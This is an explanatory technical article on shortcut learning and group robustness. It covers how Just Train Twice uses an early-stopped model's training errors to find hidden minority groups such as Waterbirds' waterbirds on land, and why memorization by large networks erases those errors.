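# How memorization of small minority groups erases the errors used to find them

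## How can a model's training mistakes reveal a group that nobody labelled?

A classifier is a program that gives an input a label, for example, the type of bird shown in a photograph. Engineers usually build one by standard training, also called empirical risk minimization. They collect labelled examples and adjust the model until its average loss on them is as low as they can get it. The loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. A model with a low average loss can still fail on one rare kind of input, and if nobody recorded which examples are of that kind, nobody can look up how the model does on them.

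One family of methods searches for such hidden groups among the training examples that a first model gets wrong. These methods work only if the first model makes mistakes. Large neural networks are often overparameterized, meaning that they have enough capacity to reach zero training error. They can reach it by memorization, which means fitting a training example through details peculiar to it, so that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it. A network that memorizes the members of a rare group makes no training errors on them but still fails on new members.

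### Shortcuts, core features and groups

The usual textbook example is a classifier that separates cows from camels by whether the ground is grass or sand. Kumar (2026) also uses it in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most training examples but is not what the task is about. The animal is the core feature, which predicts the label everywhere, including for a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of relying on shortcuts. Other authors use "spurious correlation" to mean much the same thing as "shortcut".

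To study shortcuts under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset named Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type stand in front of the matching background. Bird type and background together define four groups, with these counts as *SAGE* (2026), a recent paper on spurious correlations, lists them:

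| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A model that ignored the bird and answered from the background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. The other 240 images are the two minority groups, where this shortcut gives the wrong label. The test set splits each bird type equally between the two backgrounds so that it has enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

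The measure that matters is worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on whichever group the model $f$ handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right]$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ its label and $g$ runs over the groups. Average accuracy is nearly blind to the problem. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set when they compute it, so a model that got every single waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points. With standard training, their network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

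Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the same paper, addresses the problem directly by minimizing the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss over all examples. It needs a group label on every training example, so researchers without such labels mostly use it as a yardstick for how well they could hope to do.

Group labels take a lot of work to collect. For a classifier of toxic online comments, somebody would have to suspect beforehand that demographic identities are the shortcut, and then mark every comment with every identity it mentions.

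### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, JTT, that does not need group labels on the training set. It relies on the empirical observation that a model with limited capacity or limited training tends to fit the examples that an easy shortcut explains and get the exceptions wrong. Its mistakes are therefore a rough list of the exceptions.

In the first stage they train an identification model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ by standard training, but only for $T$ steps. Then they collect the error set, which is every training example that this model misclassifies:

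$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) \ \text{such that}\ \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

In the second stage they train a final model from the beginning on all the data, with the loss of each error-set example multiplied by a factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

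Here $\theta$ is the final model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. In practice, they put $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each error-set example into the training data, so $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$ is standard training. On Waterbirds, both models were ResNet-50s, a common image network, pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. The best settings were $T = 60$ epochs (passes through the training set) and $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 100$.

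Choosing the best settings still requires group labels. Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the ordinary training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate, smaller set of images with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Shrinking the labelled validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 images, did not reduce this accuracy (86.9%), but shrinking it to a twentieth reduced it to 76.0%. JTT therefore still needs some group labels, though few, and somebody has to know what the groups are.

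### What the error set contained

Recall and precision measure how well an error set captures a group. Recall is the share of the group that the error set contains, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. Liu and colleagues measured both on Waterbirds, using true group labels they had kept out of JTT's training. For waterbirds on land, the worst group, recall was 87.5% and precision was 19.1%. A random pick from the training set would have an expected precision of 1.2%, the group's share of that set.

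In images, the identification model got about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land wrong, and these 49 sat in an error set of about 257. Four out of five images in the set were something else. The authors also give each group's enrichment, the factor by which the group is more common in the error set than in the training data, and from these factors one can work back to approximate counts (they add up to 258 because of rounding):

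| Group | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | about 49 of 56 | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | about 69 of 184 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | about 136 of 1,057 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | about 4 of 3,498 | 0.1% |

The mistakes only partly match the exceptions. More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, whose background points to the *right* label. The set also misses most of the landbirds on water, which are a minority group too. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is label imbalance: only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained model tends to answer "landbird".

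The last column suggests that the error set is more than a list of birds with the rarer label, because it allows a comparison between backgrounds with the label held fixed. The identification model got 87.5% of waterbirds wrong on land and 13% wrong on water. It got 37% of landbirds wrong on water and almost none wrong on land. The background makes a large difference for both labels, so the shortcut does drive the errors, and the label imbalance adds to them.

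Low precision also does less harm than one might expect. When the final model trains on 100 copies of each of the 257 images and one copy of each of the other 4,538, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training data to roughly 16%. Many of the extra copies show waterbirds on water, which hardly needed more training, but the repetition doesn't force the model to misclassify them.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, the label is blond or not blond, and the shortcut is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the shortcut because they are common in contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic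 identity. The last column below follows from the other three (recall times base rate, divided by precision) and is not in their paper.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Base rate | Error set as share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | "Neither" pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
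| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

The pattern of errors in CelebA looks like the one in Waterbirds, on a larger scale. The smallest group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The identification model misclassified nearly all of those 1,387.

The MultiNLI result is much weaker than its 67.1% recall suggests. The error set contains about 30% of the training data, and a random set of that size would contain about 30% of any group, so the recall is only a little more than double the chance level.

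In CivilComments, all eight groups of toxic comments, one per identity, have an enrichment of about 8.5, and all eight groups of non-toxic comments are below 0.1. Among comments that mention an identity, the error set is therefore nearly the same as the set of toxic comments, which the labels already identify. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. So the evidence that mistakes can reveal a hidden group comes mainly from Waterbirds and CelebA.

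### What the final model gained

Worst-group test accuracy improved on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. (Liu and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%, but the figures in the table work out to 75%.) The share ranged from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. This fits the error sets described above, since the MultiNLI set was poor and the CivilComments set was close to a label-balancing scheme that would have worked anyway. JTT also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

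The 72.6% for standard training on Waterbirds is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had found. Liu and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point for standard training by worst-group validation accuracy, as they did for JTT, which makes their comparison fair and fairly demanding. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 62.6% for standard training on Waterbirds, 83.8% for JTT and 90.6% for group DRO, so JTT again closes about three quarters of the gap between standard training and group DRO. They describe selection by errors or high loss as still a prominent line of work, although their own method avoids it.

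On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried periodically replacing the error set with the final model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 86.8% with one every 30, so occasional updates did no harm and may have helped a little. More frequent updates lowered accuracy, to 72.1% with an update every 20 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10. They have no explanation for the drop and list the question as future work.

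### Does it matter which members the error set finds?

An error set might help because it contains especially instructive images, or just because it contains the groups in useful proportions. To test which, Liu and colleagues took the Waterbirds error set and replaced each image with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. When they instead removed all waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The group composition of the error set seems to matter much more than which members of each group it contains.

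The swap test is a weak test for waterbirds on land, the group of most interest. The error set already held about 49 of the 56 images in that group, and any two selections of 49 from 56 share at least 42, so the swap can't have changed much unless the random draws repeated a lot of images. The test is more informative about waterbirds on water, where the error set held 136 of 1,057 images and most of the replacements were new.

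A coarser version of the swap fits the same reading. Liu and colleagues sorted the images into only two classes, by whether the background matched the bird, and drew replacements from within each class. Replacing the matched images hurt performance far more than replacing the mismatched ones. Nearly all the matched images in the error set were waterbirds, whereas about 77% of the matched images in the training data are landbirds on land, so a random draw fills the set mostly with the one group that needs no help. They also tried giving extra weight to the two minority groups alone, using the true labels, and reached only 75.9%, well below JTT. A perfect list of exceptions, all given the same weight, would therefore have been worse than the messy error set, because it does not correct the imbalance between the labels.

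The first model doesn't have to misclassify every member of a hidden group, or the most typical members, as long as its mistakes fall heavily enough on the right groups. But it does have to make mistakes on its own training data. The standard models trained by Sagawa and colleagues, which had 60.0% accuracy on the worst test group, classified 100% of their Waterbirds training images correctly, including waterbirds on land. If one of them had been the identification model, $E$ would have been empty, every weight in JTT's objective would have been 1, and the final model would have been the result of standard training again. Liu and colleagues therefore use $T$ to cut the first stage short, which keeps the identification model from "potentially overfitting the training data and yielding an empty error set". This is why the final accuracy suffers when $T$ is too large, though it also suffers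 when $T$ is too small.

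## Why does a large network memorize the exceptions instead of learning the core feature?

A large network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds in at least two ways. It can learn to tell the birds apart, or it can classify by background and memorize the 240 exceptions. Since both solutions have zero training error, that error can't explain why a network learns one and not the other. The explanation has to lie in the training procedure's tendency to reach some zero-error solutions and not others, which researchers call an inductive bias.

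Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argued that training favors solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. On Waterbirds, a network that classifies by the background has to memorize 240 images. A network that classifies by the bird has to memorize every image in which it can't detect the bird well, and these can occur anywhere in the training set of 4,795. If there are many more than 240 of them, classifying by the background takes less memorization.

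### The smallest weights that fit everything

The exact version of this argument concerns linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or -1 according to the sign of the sum $w \cdot x$. The margin of an example is $y\,(w \cdot x)$, where $y$ is its label. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the sum moves further from zero on the correct side.

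When some choice of weights gets every training example right, the usual logistic loss has no lowest point, because scaling all the weights up always lowers it a little further. The direction of the weight vector does settle, however. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step way of lowering a loss, converges to the direction of the solution to this problem:

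$$\min_{w}\; \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every training example } i$$

The max-margin classifier is the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It gets its name because, for weights of a fixed total size, it makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The loss does not need an explicit term favoring small weights.

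A small example, meant as an illustration rather than a result from the literature, shows what this does to a minority. Only the group sizes come from Waterbirds. Of the $n$ = 4,795 examples, $n_{\text{maj}}$ = 4,555 follow the shortcut and $n_{\text{min}}$ = 240 contradict it. The shortcut is a single number, +1 or -1. Each example also has its own noise vector, which is perpendicular to every other example's and has squared length $s$ = 100. The classifier has no core feature to use.

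Let $u$ be the weight on the shortcut. A majority example gets a margin of $u$ from the shortcut and needs another $1-u$ from its own noise. For a minority example the shortcut contributes $-u$, so the noise has to supply $1+u$. Raising one example's margin by an amount $m$ through its noise adds $m^2/s$ to the squared weights. The total is therefore

$$u^2 + \frac{n_{\text{maj}}(1-u)^2 + n_{\text{min}}(1+u)^2}{s}$$

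and it is smallest at

$$u = \frac{n_{\text{maj}} - n_{\text{min}}}{n + s} = \frac{4{,}315}{4{,}895} \approx 0.88$$

| | Majority example | Minority example |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from the shortcut | +0.88 | -0.88 |
| Margin from the example's own noise | +0.12 | +1.88 |
| Total margin in training | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of an unseen example of this kind | +0.88 | -0.88 |

The classifier fits every training example with the same margin, so neither training errors nor margins distinguish the two groups. The memorized noise doesn't help it classify an unseen example, whose noise is perpendicular to all the noise it memorized. It therefore relies on the shortcut alone, which gives every unseen minority example the wrong label. The groups still differ in the classifier's weights, where the weight on a training example's own noise is about 16 times larger for a minority example than for a majority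 example.

The squared weights sum to about 9.9, of which the 240 exceptions account for 8.5. Memorizing all 4,795 examples without using the shortcut would require a sum of about 48.

### What a noisy core feature costs

In the model that Sagawa and colleagues analyze, the classifier has a core feature as well. Each input consists of a core feature, a shortcut and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

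Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and $a$ is +1 or -1. It equals the label $y$ in the majority and $-y$ in the minority. The noise features carry no information about $y$ or $a$. They represent the example-specific features of a real input, and $N$ represents model size. For large $N$, each noise vector has a squared length close to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and is nearly perpendicular to all the others, much as in the small example.

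Two propositions compare the cost of the two strategies. Both hold with high probability once $N$ is large enough, under the same conditions on the noise levels as the theorem below. Proposition 1 concerns classifiers that put no weight on the core feature. At least one of them fits all the training data with

$$\|w\|_2^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

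Proposition 2 concerns classifiers that put no weight on the shortcut. Every one of them that fits the training data has

$$\|w\|_2^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

where $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are positive constants. The shortcut strategy pays a fixed amount for the majority and then a price per exception. The core strategy pays a price per example of the whole training set, because in some fixed fraction of all examples the noise in the core feature pushes the margin below 1. A larger weight on the core feature can't remove this cost. It helps examples in which the feature has the right sign and makes the others worse. When $n_{\text{min}}$ is tiny compared with $n$, the shortcut strategy needs the smaller weights.

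The propositions cover only the two extremes, classifiers that ignore one of the two features altogether. Theorem 1 extends the argument to every classifier that fits the data. It says that the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 2/3 on its worst group, with high probability and for all large enough $N$, under these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| $p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ | At least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example |
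| $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$ | A core feature whose sign is wrong in 16% of examples or more |
| $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le \frac{1}{16 \log 100 n_{\text{maj}}}$ | A shortcut with almost no noise |
| $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$ | Memorization that is not too cheap |
| $n_{\text{min}} \ge 100$ | A minority that is small as a share but not in absolute number |

The small example also needs a limit similar to the one on $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. If $s$ were far larger than $n$, memorizing every example would require only very small weights, and $u$ would shrink towards zero.

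With no noise features ($N = 0$), the classifier can't memorize. The theorem for this case assumes that $p_{\text{maj}} = 1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0$, and that both groups grow without limit. Training with a reweighted loss in which each group counts equally then gives a worst-group error below 1/4.

These conditions are extreme. Together they imply at least 200,000 majority examples. Waterbirds has only 19 majority examples for each minority example, compared with 2,000 in the theorem. The theorem proves that the effect can happen and shows which quantities it depends on, but it doesn't predict whether the effect happens in Waterbirds.

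Simulations with milder settings partly fill the gap. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, with a core feature much noisier than the shortcut, and trained models of increasing size with the reweighted loss. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training data. In very large models, the error levelled off at around 55%. Any one of three changes to the data stopped larger size from doing harm: removing the signal from the shortcut, making the two groups equally large, or making the shortcut noisier than the core feature. All three results would be expected if the harm depends on how much the model memorizes.

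### Model size on real images

Sagawa and colleagues also varied model size on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, converted the network's output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained a logistic regression on those. They trained all of these models with the reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. This requires group labels, which someone searching for an unknown group wouldn't have.

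| Dataset | Model size | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large enough for zero training error | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough for zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

As the models grew, average test error fell but worst-group error rose. The large models had the highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from both groups correctly.

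The small models matter most for the argument because they show that even a model of that size can extract a usable core feature from these images. They got about three quarters of the worst group right on the test set. A large model could have used the same feature and memorized whatever the small one couldn't fit. Instead, the large models fitted the worst group in a way that carried over much less to new images, as one would expect if that solution takes less memorization. But the experiments don't measure how much memorization each solution would have needed, so the image results are linked to the smallest-weight argument only by resemblance.

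### A perfect core feature can lose too

The argument so far depends on the core feature being noisier than the shortcut. This is debatable for Waterbirds, because the bird in the picture fully determines the label. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that a network might still learn the shortcut instead of a reliable core feature if using the core feature took larger weights.

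Suppose we add to the small example a core feature that equals $c$ times the label in every example, with no noise. If $c = 1$, the core feature is as large as the shortcut, and the smallest-weight solution relies on it almost entirely. An unseen minority example then has a margin of about +0.83, so it is classified correctly. If $c = 0.2$, the margin is about -0.35, and the example is misclassified. The margin changes sign when $c$ is roughly 0.3. A faint feature needs a large weight to have any effect, so using a perfect but faint core feature can take more total weight than using a strong shortcut and memorizing 240 exceptions.

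Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, made this the centre of a rival account. In their model the core feature is exactly the label, the shortcut is $B$ times a number that usually agrees with the label, and the remaining features are noise. Theorem 1 in their paper says that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if there are enough training examples, fewer than a tenth of them are exceptions, and

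$$d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k}$$

where $d$ is the number of input features, $k$ the number of exceptions, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first inequality gives the classifier enough noise features to memorize the exceptions, and the second makes the shortcut strong.

The proof shows why memorization hardly disturbs the majority. It builds the weights by multiplying each exception's noise vector by the sign of its label, adding the results, and scaling the sum. Each exception's margin then grows in proportion to $d$, because its own noise is in the sum. For a majority example, the effect is a sum of random terms that mostly cancel, so it grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. With enough noise features, the classifier can therefore get the exceptions right without getting majority examples wrong.

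A model can memorize the exceptions even when it has fewer weights than training examples, according to Puli and colleagues. In their simulation, they trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, about 100 of which were exceptions, with $B = 10$. The model classified all the training examples correctly, and its loss fell to around $10^{-9}$. On new data it got about 90% of the examples that follow the shortcut right, but only about 30% of the exceptions. It still had about three times as many weights as exceptions, and a corollary of the theorem requires such a surplus, since $k$ has to stay below $d$ divided by a multiple of $\log(3n)$. Capacity seems to matter relative to the size of the minority, not the whole dataset, so even a modest model has room to memorize a very small group, which makes that group harder to find.

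Puli and colleagues blame training's tendency to maximize the margin, not the size of the model, and propose losses that push all margins towards the same value. They prove that when $d < n$, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature. The condition is necessary because in the small example above, which has at least as many noise directions as examples, the classifier gives every training example the same margin and still relies on the shortcut for new data. They report that their losses match or beat two-stage methods such as JTT on several image and language tasks. This supports the idea that the choice of loss matters, but the theorem can't explain the results for a network large enough to memorize everything.

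### The same training accuracy, two different models

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that can memorize with one that can't. The inputs again contain a core feature, a shortcut scaled up by a factor $\gamma$, and a set of example-specific features. In the simulations, the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and $\gamma$ is 5. The two cases differ only in whether the example-specific features vary.

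If only the core feature and the shortcut vary between examples, the model can't memorize individual ones. Standard training first learns the shortcut, because it is the larger feature, and gets nearly all the majority right. The remaining loss then comes from the minority, and the model can lower it only by shifting weight to the core feature. It eventually classifies unseen examples of both groups correctly.

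If the example-specific features do vary, training starts the same way. But when only the minority's loss is left, the model can lower it by memorizing those examples, and after that nothing pushes it to learn the core feature. The model then fits every training example but fails on unseen minority examples.

Their Theorem 2.2 states both outcomes for a linear model under standard training. The general conditions are a regularization strength $\lambda$ (the size of the penalty on large weights) that goes to zero, a number of examples $n$ that goes to infinity with $\lambda\sqrt{n} \to \infty$, and a shortcut that agrees with the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the model's answer and $\sigma_\epsilon$ the spread of the example-specific features. The theorem has three parts:

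- On training examples, $\Pr(\hat y(x) = y) \to 1$ in both cases.
- Without example-specific features ($\sigma_\epsilon \to 0$), $\Pr(\hat y(x) = y) \to 1$ on unseen examples too, and the model relies on the core feature alone.
- With example-specific features ($\sigma_\epsilon$ bounded away from zero), $\Pr(\hat y(x) = a) \to 1$ on unseen examples, so the model always answers with what the shortcut indicates. This part also requires $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of example-specific features and $m$ the number of majority examples.

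The result without example-specific features is easy to verify when the core feature and the shortcut have no noise, as the proof assumes. Let $w_y$ be the weight on the core feature and $w_a$ the weight on the shortcut. Majority examples require $w_y + \gamma w_a \ge 1$ and minority examples require $w_y - \gamma w_a \ge 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives $w_y \ge 1$, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_y = 1$ and $w_a = 0$.

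The result with example-specific features needs more caution. The last step of its proof relies on the theorem by Puli and colleagues, which has stricter conditions. The exceptions must make up less than a tenth of the data, and $d$ must exceed a multiple of $k \log(3n)$, not just of $\log n$. The difference is large when $k$ grows with the data. A linear model with far fewer example-specific features than exceptions can't memorize every exception, so the stricter conditions seem to be the right ones for this result.

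An identification model that has learned the core feature and one that has memorized every exception both classify the training examples correctly, so a method that collects training mistakes finds none in either case. An empty error set could therefore mean that no group needs help, or that a group needs a lot of help and the model has fitted each of its members separately.

### Does memorization cause the failure or hide it?

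Bayat and colleagues say that a shortcut alone need not do lasting harm, but that a shortcut combined with memorization causes poor generalization. They also say that memorization hides a network's failure to learn the core feature. If memorization causes the failure, preventing it should make a model learn the core feature. If memorization only hides the failure, preventing it would leave the model just as dependent on the shortcut, but with visible errors.

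Sagawa and colleagues' own results count against memorization as a general cause of high worst-group error, since the failure also occurs without it. In an appendix, they repeat the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments with standard training instead of the reweighted loss. The worst-group test error is high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Models too small to fit their training data do no better on the worst group than models that memorize all of it.

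Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested standard training across a wider range of networks, varying depth and width in several image architectures and in the language model BERT. They trained the models to an average training accuracy at or near 100%. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group, and on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained models did steadily better. Going from a pretrained ResNet18 to a ResNet152 cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. On CelebA, size made no significant difference.

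Pham and colleagues found that size neither hurt nor helped networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks differ from smaller ones in both their capacity to memorize and the quality of their pretrained features, whereas networks that start from random weights have no pretrained features. The gains from larger pretrained networks may therefore come from better core features, with extra capacity making little difference by itself. This is an inference, since the experiments did not separate the effects of features and capacity.

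Theoretical results on model size are also mixed. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied random-features models, which resemble two-layer networks with a fixed first layer. Their two groups have identical inputs but different true rules connecting inputs to outputs. When the models predict a number, increasing their size reduces the minority's error or leaves it unchanged. When they predict a label, simulations show that size helps the minority if the angle between the two rules is acute, meaning the rules mostly agree, and harms it if the angle is obtuse.

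This carries over to shortcuts, though only loosely. Suppose the majority's rule adds the core feature and the shortcut, and the minority's rule subtracts the shortcut from the core feature. The angle between the two rules is acute when the core feature has the larger weight and obtuse when the shortcut does. A larger network would then harm the minority only when the shortcut has the larger weight, which is roughly what Sagawa and colleagues found in simulations.

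Most of these results are consistent once we account for how well the model in question can predict the label from the core feature. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples and the core feature has the least noise that the theorem by Sagawa and colleagues allows, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$. The classifier with the lowest possible average error uses both features. On a typical minority example, the core feature adds 2 to the log-odds of the right label, and the shortcut subtracts $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. This classifier has an average error of only about 4%, but it gets about 68% of the minority wrong. It does so without memorizing anything, because relying on the shortcut is the best way to get a low average error when the core feature is this noisy.

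If every group counts equally, the shortcut carries no information, so by the same reasoning the model should learn only the core feature. That would explain why small models do well with the reweighted loss and badly with standard training. It also fits the size of their errors. The small reweighted models still misclassified about a quarter of the worst group, so the core feature they could extract was noisy.

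Memorization then causes failure in two situations. The first is training with a reweighted loss, which would push a small model towards the core feature but has little effect on a model that can memorize the exceptions. The second is training with a core feature clean enough to fit all the training data, as in the comparison by Bayat and colleagues. With standard training and a noisy core feature, the model relies on the shortcut whether or not it memorizes, and memorization mainly removes the errors that would have revealed this reliance.

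JTT trains its identification model in the standard way, so if the core feature is noisy, a model that can't memorize would still rely on the shortcut and misclassify many of the exceptions. JTT needs those errors to find the exceptions. If the core feature is clean, the same model could learn it given enough time, and its errors would disappear without any memorization.

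## When do the mistakes disappear, and why does that force early stopping?

An identification model goes through three phases in training. At first it has learned almost nothing and makes errors in every group. Then it learns the shortcut, which gets most majority examples right and leaves the errors mostly in the minority group. Finally, if it has the capacity, it memorizes the exceptions and makes no training errors. An error set is useful only if it comes from the middle phase. The length of that phase depends on how much faster the model learns a feature shared by thousands of examples than details specific to one.

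### The small example over time

The small example above, with its 4,555 majority examples, 240 exceptions and no core feature, is simple enough to follow throughout training. Suppose gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, takes very small steps and minimizes the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (1-m_i)^2$, where $m_i$ is the margin of training example $i$. It ends at the same weights as before, with a margin of 1 for every training example.

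Let $r_i = 1 - m_i$ be the part of the margin that is still missing, and let $g_i$ be +1 for a majority example and -1 for an exception. The missing part then changes according to

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -s\,r_i \;-\; g_i \sum_j g_j\, r_j$$

The first term comes from the example's own noise, and only that example acts on it. The second comes from the shortcut, where all $n$ examples act on one shared weight. The sum $\sum_j g_j r_j$ therefore shrinks at the rate $n+s$, and whatever remains shrinks at the much slower rate $s$. Since every $r_i$ starts at 1, the margins are

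$$m_{\text{maj}}(t) = 1 - c\,e^{-(n+s)t} - (1-c)\,e^{-st}$$

$$m_{\text{min}}(t) = 1 + c\,e^{-(n+s)t} - (1+c)\,e^{-st}$$

with $c = (n_{\text{maj}} - n_{\text{min}})/n \approx 0.90$. For $s = 100$ they develop as follows:

| Time, in multiples of $1/(n+s)$ | Majority training example | Minority training example | Unseen minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.57 | -0.53 | -0.56 |
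| 3 | +0.86 | -0.74 | -0.84 |
| 10 | +0.92 | -0.55 | -0.88 |
| 31.4 | +0.95 | 0.00 | -0.88 |
| 100 | +0.99 | +0.75 | -0.88 |

The classifier has fully learned the shortcut by time 10, and the last column stops changing. After that, only the weights on individual noise vectors grow. The minority margins cross zero at about $t = \ln(1+c)/s$, 31 times the time scale on which the classifier learns the shortcut. An error set taken just before the crossing would contain all 240 exceptions, and one taken just after would contain none. The two classifiers would still give the same answer to any new example.

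The window is narrower when memorization is easier. With $s$ = 1,000, the crossing comes at a little under 4 times the shortcut's time scale. If $s$ is larger than $n_{\text{maj}} - n_{\text{min}}$, which is 4,315 here, the minority margins never become negative and there is no middle phase.

The size of the group hardly affects when the crossing comes, because each pass through the data visits every example once, and in this model only that visit adds to the weight on the example's own noise. With 5 exceptions instead of 240, the crossing comes about 8% later, because $\ln(1+c)$ rises from 0.64 to 0.69.

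The size of the whole dataset does matter. In a larger dataset, each pass includes more examples that reinforce the shortcut but still includes each exception only once, so the window in which the mistakes are visible is wider. This may be why JTT's best settings differ so much between datasets. At the same learning rate, Liu and colleagues stopped the identification model after 60 epochs on Waterbirds but after one epoch on CelebA, which is 34 times as large. Counting repeats, the two models trained on a similar number of images, about 288,000 and 163,000. But the CelebA model trained on each image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorize any of them.

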